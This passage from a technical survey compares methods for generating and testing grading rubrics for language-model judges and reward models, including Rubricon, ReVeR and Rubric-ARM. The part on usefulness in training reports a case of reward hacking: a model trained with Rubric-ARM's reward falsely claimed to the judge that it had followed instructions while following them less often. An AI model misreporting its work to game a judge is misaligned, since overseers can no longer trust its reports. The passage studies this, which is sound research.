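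Rubricon, the pipeline by Tkachenko and colleagues, also relies on which model wrote a response. It favours criteria that a stronger model passes more often than a weaker one, and deletes a criterion if the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's is below −0.10. If four of the stronger model's five responses pass and one of the weaker model's three does, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, which counts in the criterion's favour. A criterion such as "Uses headings" could therefore be kept just because the stronger model uses headings more often.

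As a partial safeguard, Rubricon has a model write deliberately bad responses whose faults the current rubric might miss. A model reviewer that has not seen the rubric then lists the defects, and the pipeline turns the relevant ones into new criteria. This can expose faults that neither example model made, but it still depends on a model's judgment of what counts as a defect.

### Fidelity, accuracy and usefulness in training

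A learned rubric can resemble an expert's, predict preferences or help train a better model, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured all three with a system called ReVeR.

ReVeR's generator writes each rubric from the instruction alone. It divides the criteria into hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. A program counts the hard rules each response meets and uses the principle scores only to break ties. The judge can run code to check requirements such as word counts. In one example, the instruction required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other and chose correctly every time, while a rival judge that only read the responses always chose wrongly.

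Liu and Wang first trained the generator and the judge on a stronger model's rubrics and verdicts, keeping only those in which the preferred response scored higher. They then trained the generator further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to choose the preferred response.

| Measure | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of 11 tests | 68.1% | 69.1% |
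| Match with expert rubrics, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert rubrics, following instructions (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Trained model's average score, fixed preference pairs | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Trained model's average score, reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 57.4 |

The second stage made the rubrics slightly better at predicting preferences but less like the experts' rubrics. This happened because a tie earned no reward, and a graded principle can separate two responses that both satisfy every hard rule. On instruction-following tasks, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

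A requirement that both responses meet does not help predict which one a person prefers, but it still belongs in the rubric. If every reply in the shop's training data states the deadline, this kind of training does not reward a generator for keeping the criterion. The shop would discover that the criterion was missing only when a later chatbot left the deadline out.

Preference accuracy was also a poor guide to usefulness in training. Rubric-ARM predicted preferences better than the older Rubric-RM (66.3% against 63.9%). But when each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model trained with Rubric-RM improved from 53.9 to 55.1, while the one trained with Rubric-ARM fell to 51.8. The model trained with Rubric-ARM had learned to tell the judge that it had followed the instructions. It explicitly claimed this in 56 of 541 responses, compared with one for the original model, even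 though it followed the instructions less often.

Tkachenko and colleagues also tested how useful the rubrics were for training. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench after training with Rubricon's rubrics than after training with those from RRD, the best competing generator.

### The role of hand-written rubrics in these tests

| Work | Role of hand-written rubrics |
|---|---|
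| SVR on RubricBench | A competitor: the same judge used them on the same pairs |
| SVR on other benchmarks | None |
| C2 | None |
| *RubricRAG*, generated rubrics | The standard that generated rubrics had to match |
| *RubricRAG*, levels of detail | Tested against no rubric |
| *Feedback-to-Rubrics* | A reference for six of nine tasks, but not a competitor |
| *Aligning Autoresearch* | None: the comparison was with rubrics from the unoptimised prompt |
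| ReVeR | A reference for the text of the criteria; no judge applied them |
| Rubricon | The standard on four benchmarks; human preferences were the standard on RubricBench |

Only the test of SVR on RubricBench could have shown a learned rubric doing better than a hand-written one, because it scored both against human preferences. When a learned rubric is scored against an expert's rubric instead, it loses marks for every departure, even one that corrects the expert's mistake. But when human preferences are the standard, a rubric also scores higher if it reproduces the errors and biases in those preferences.
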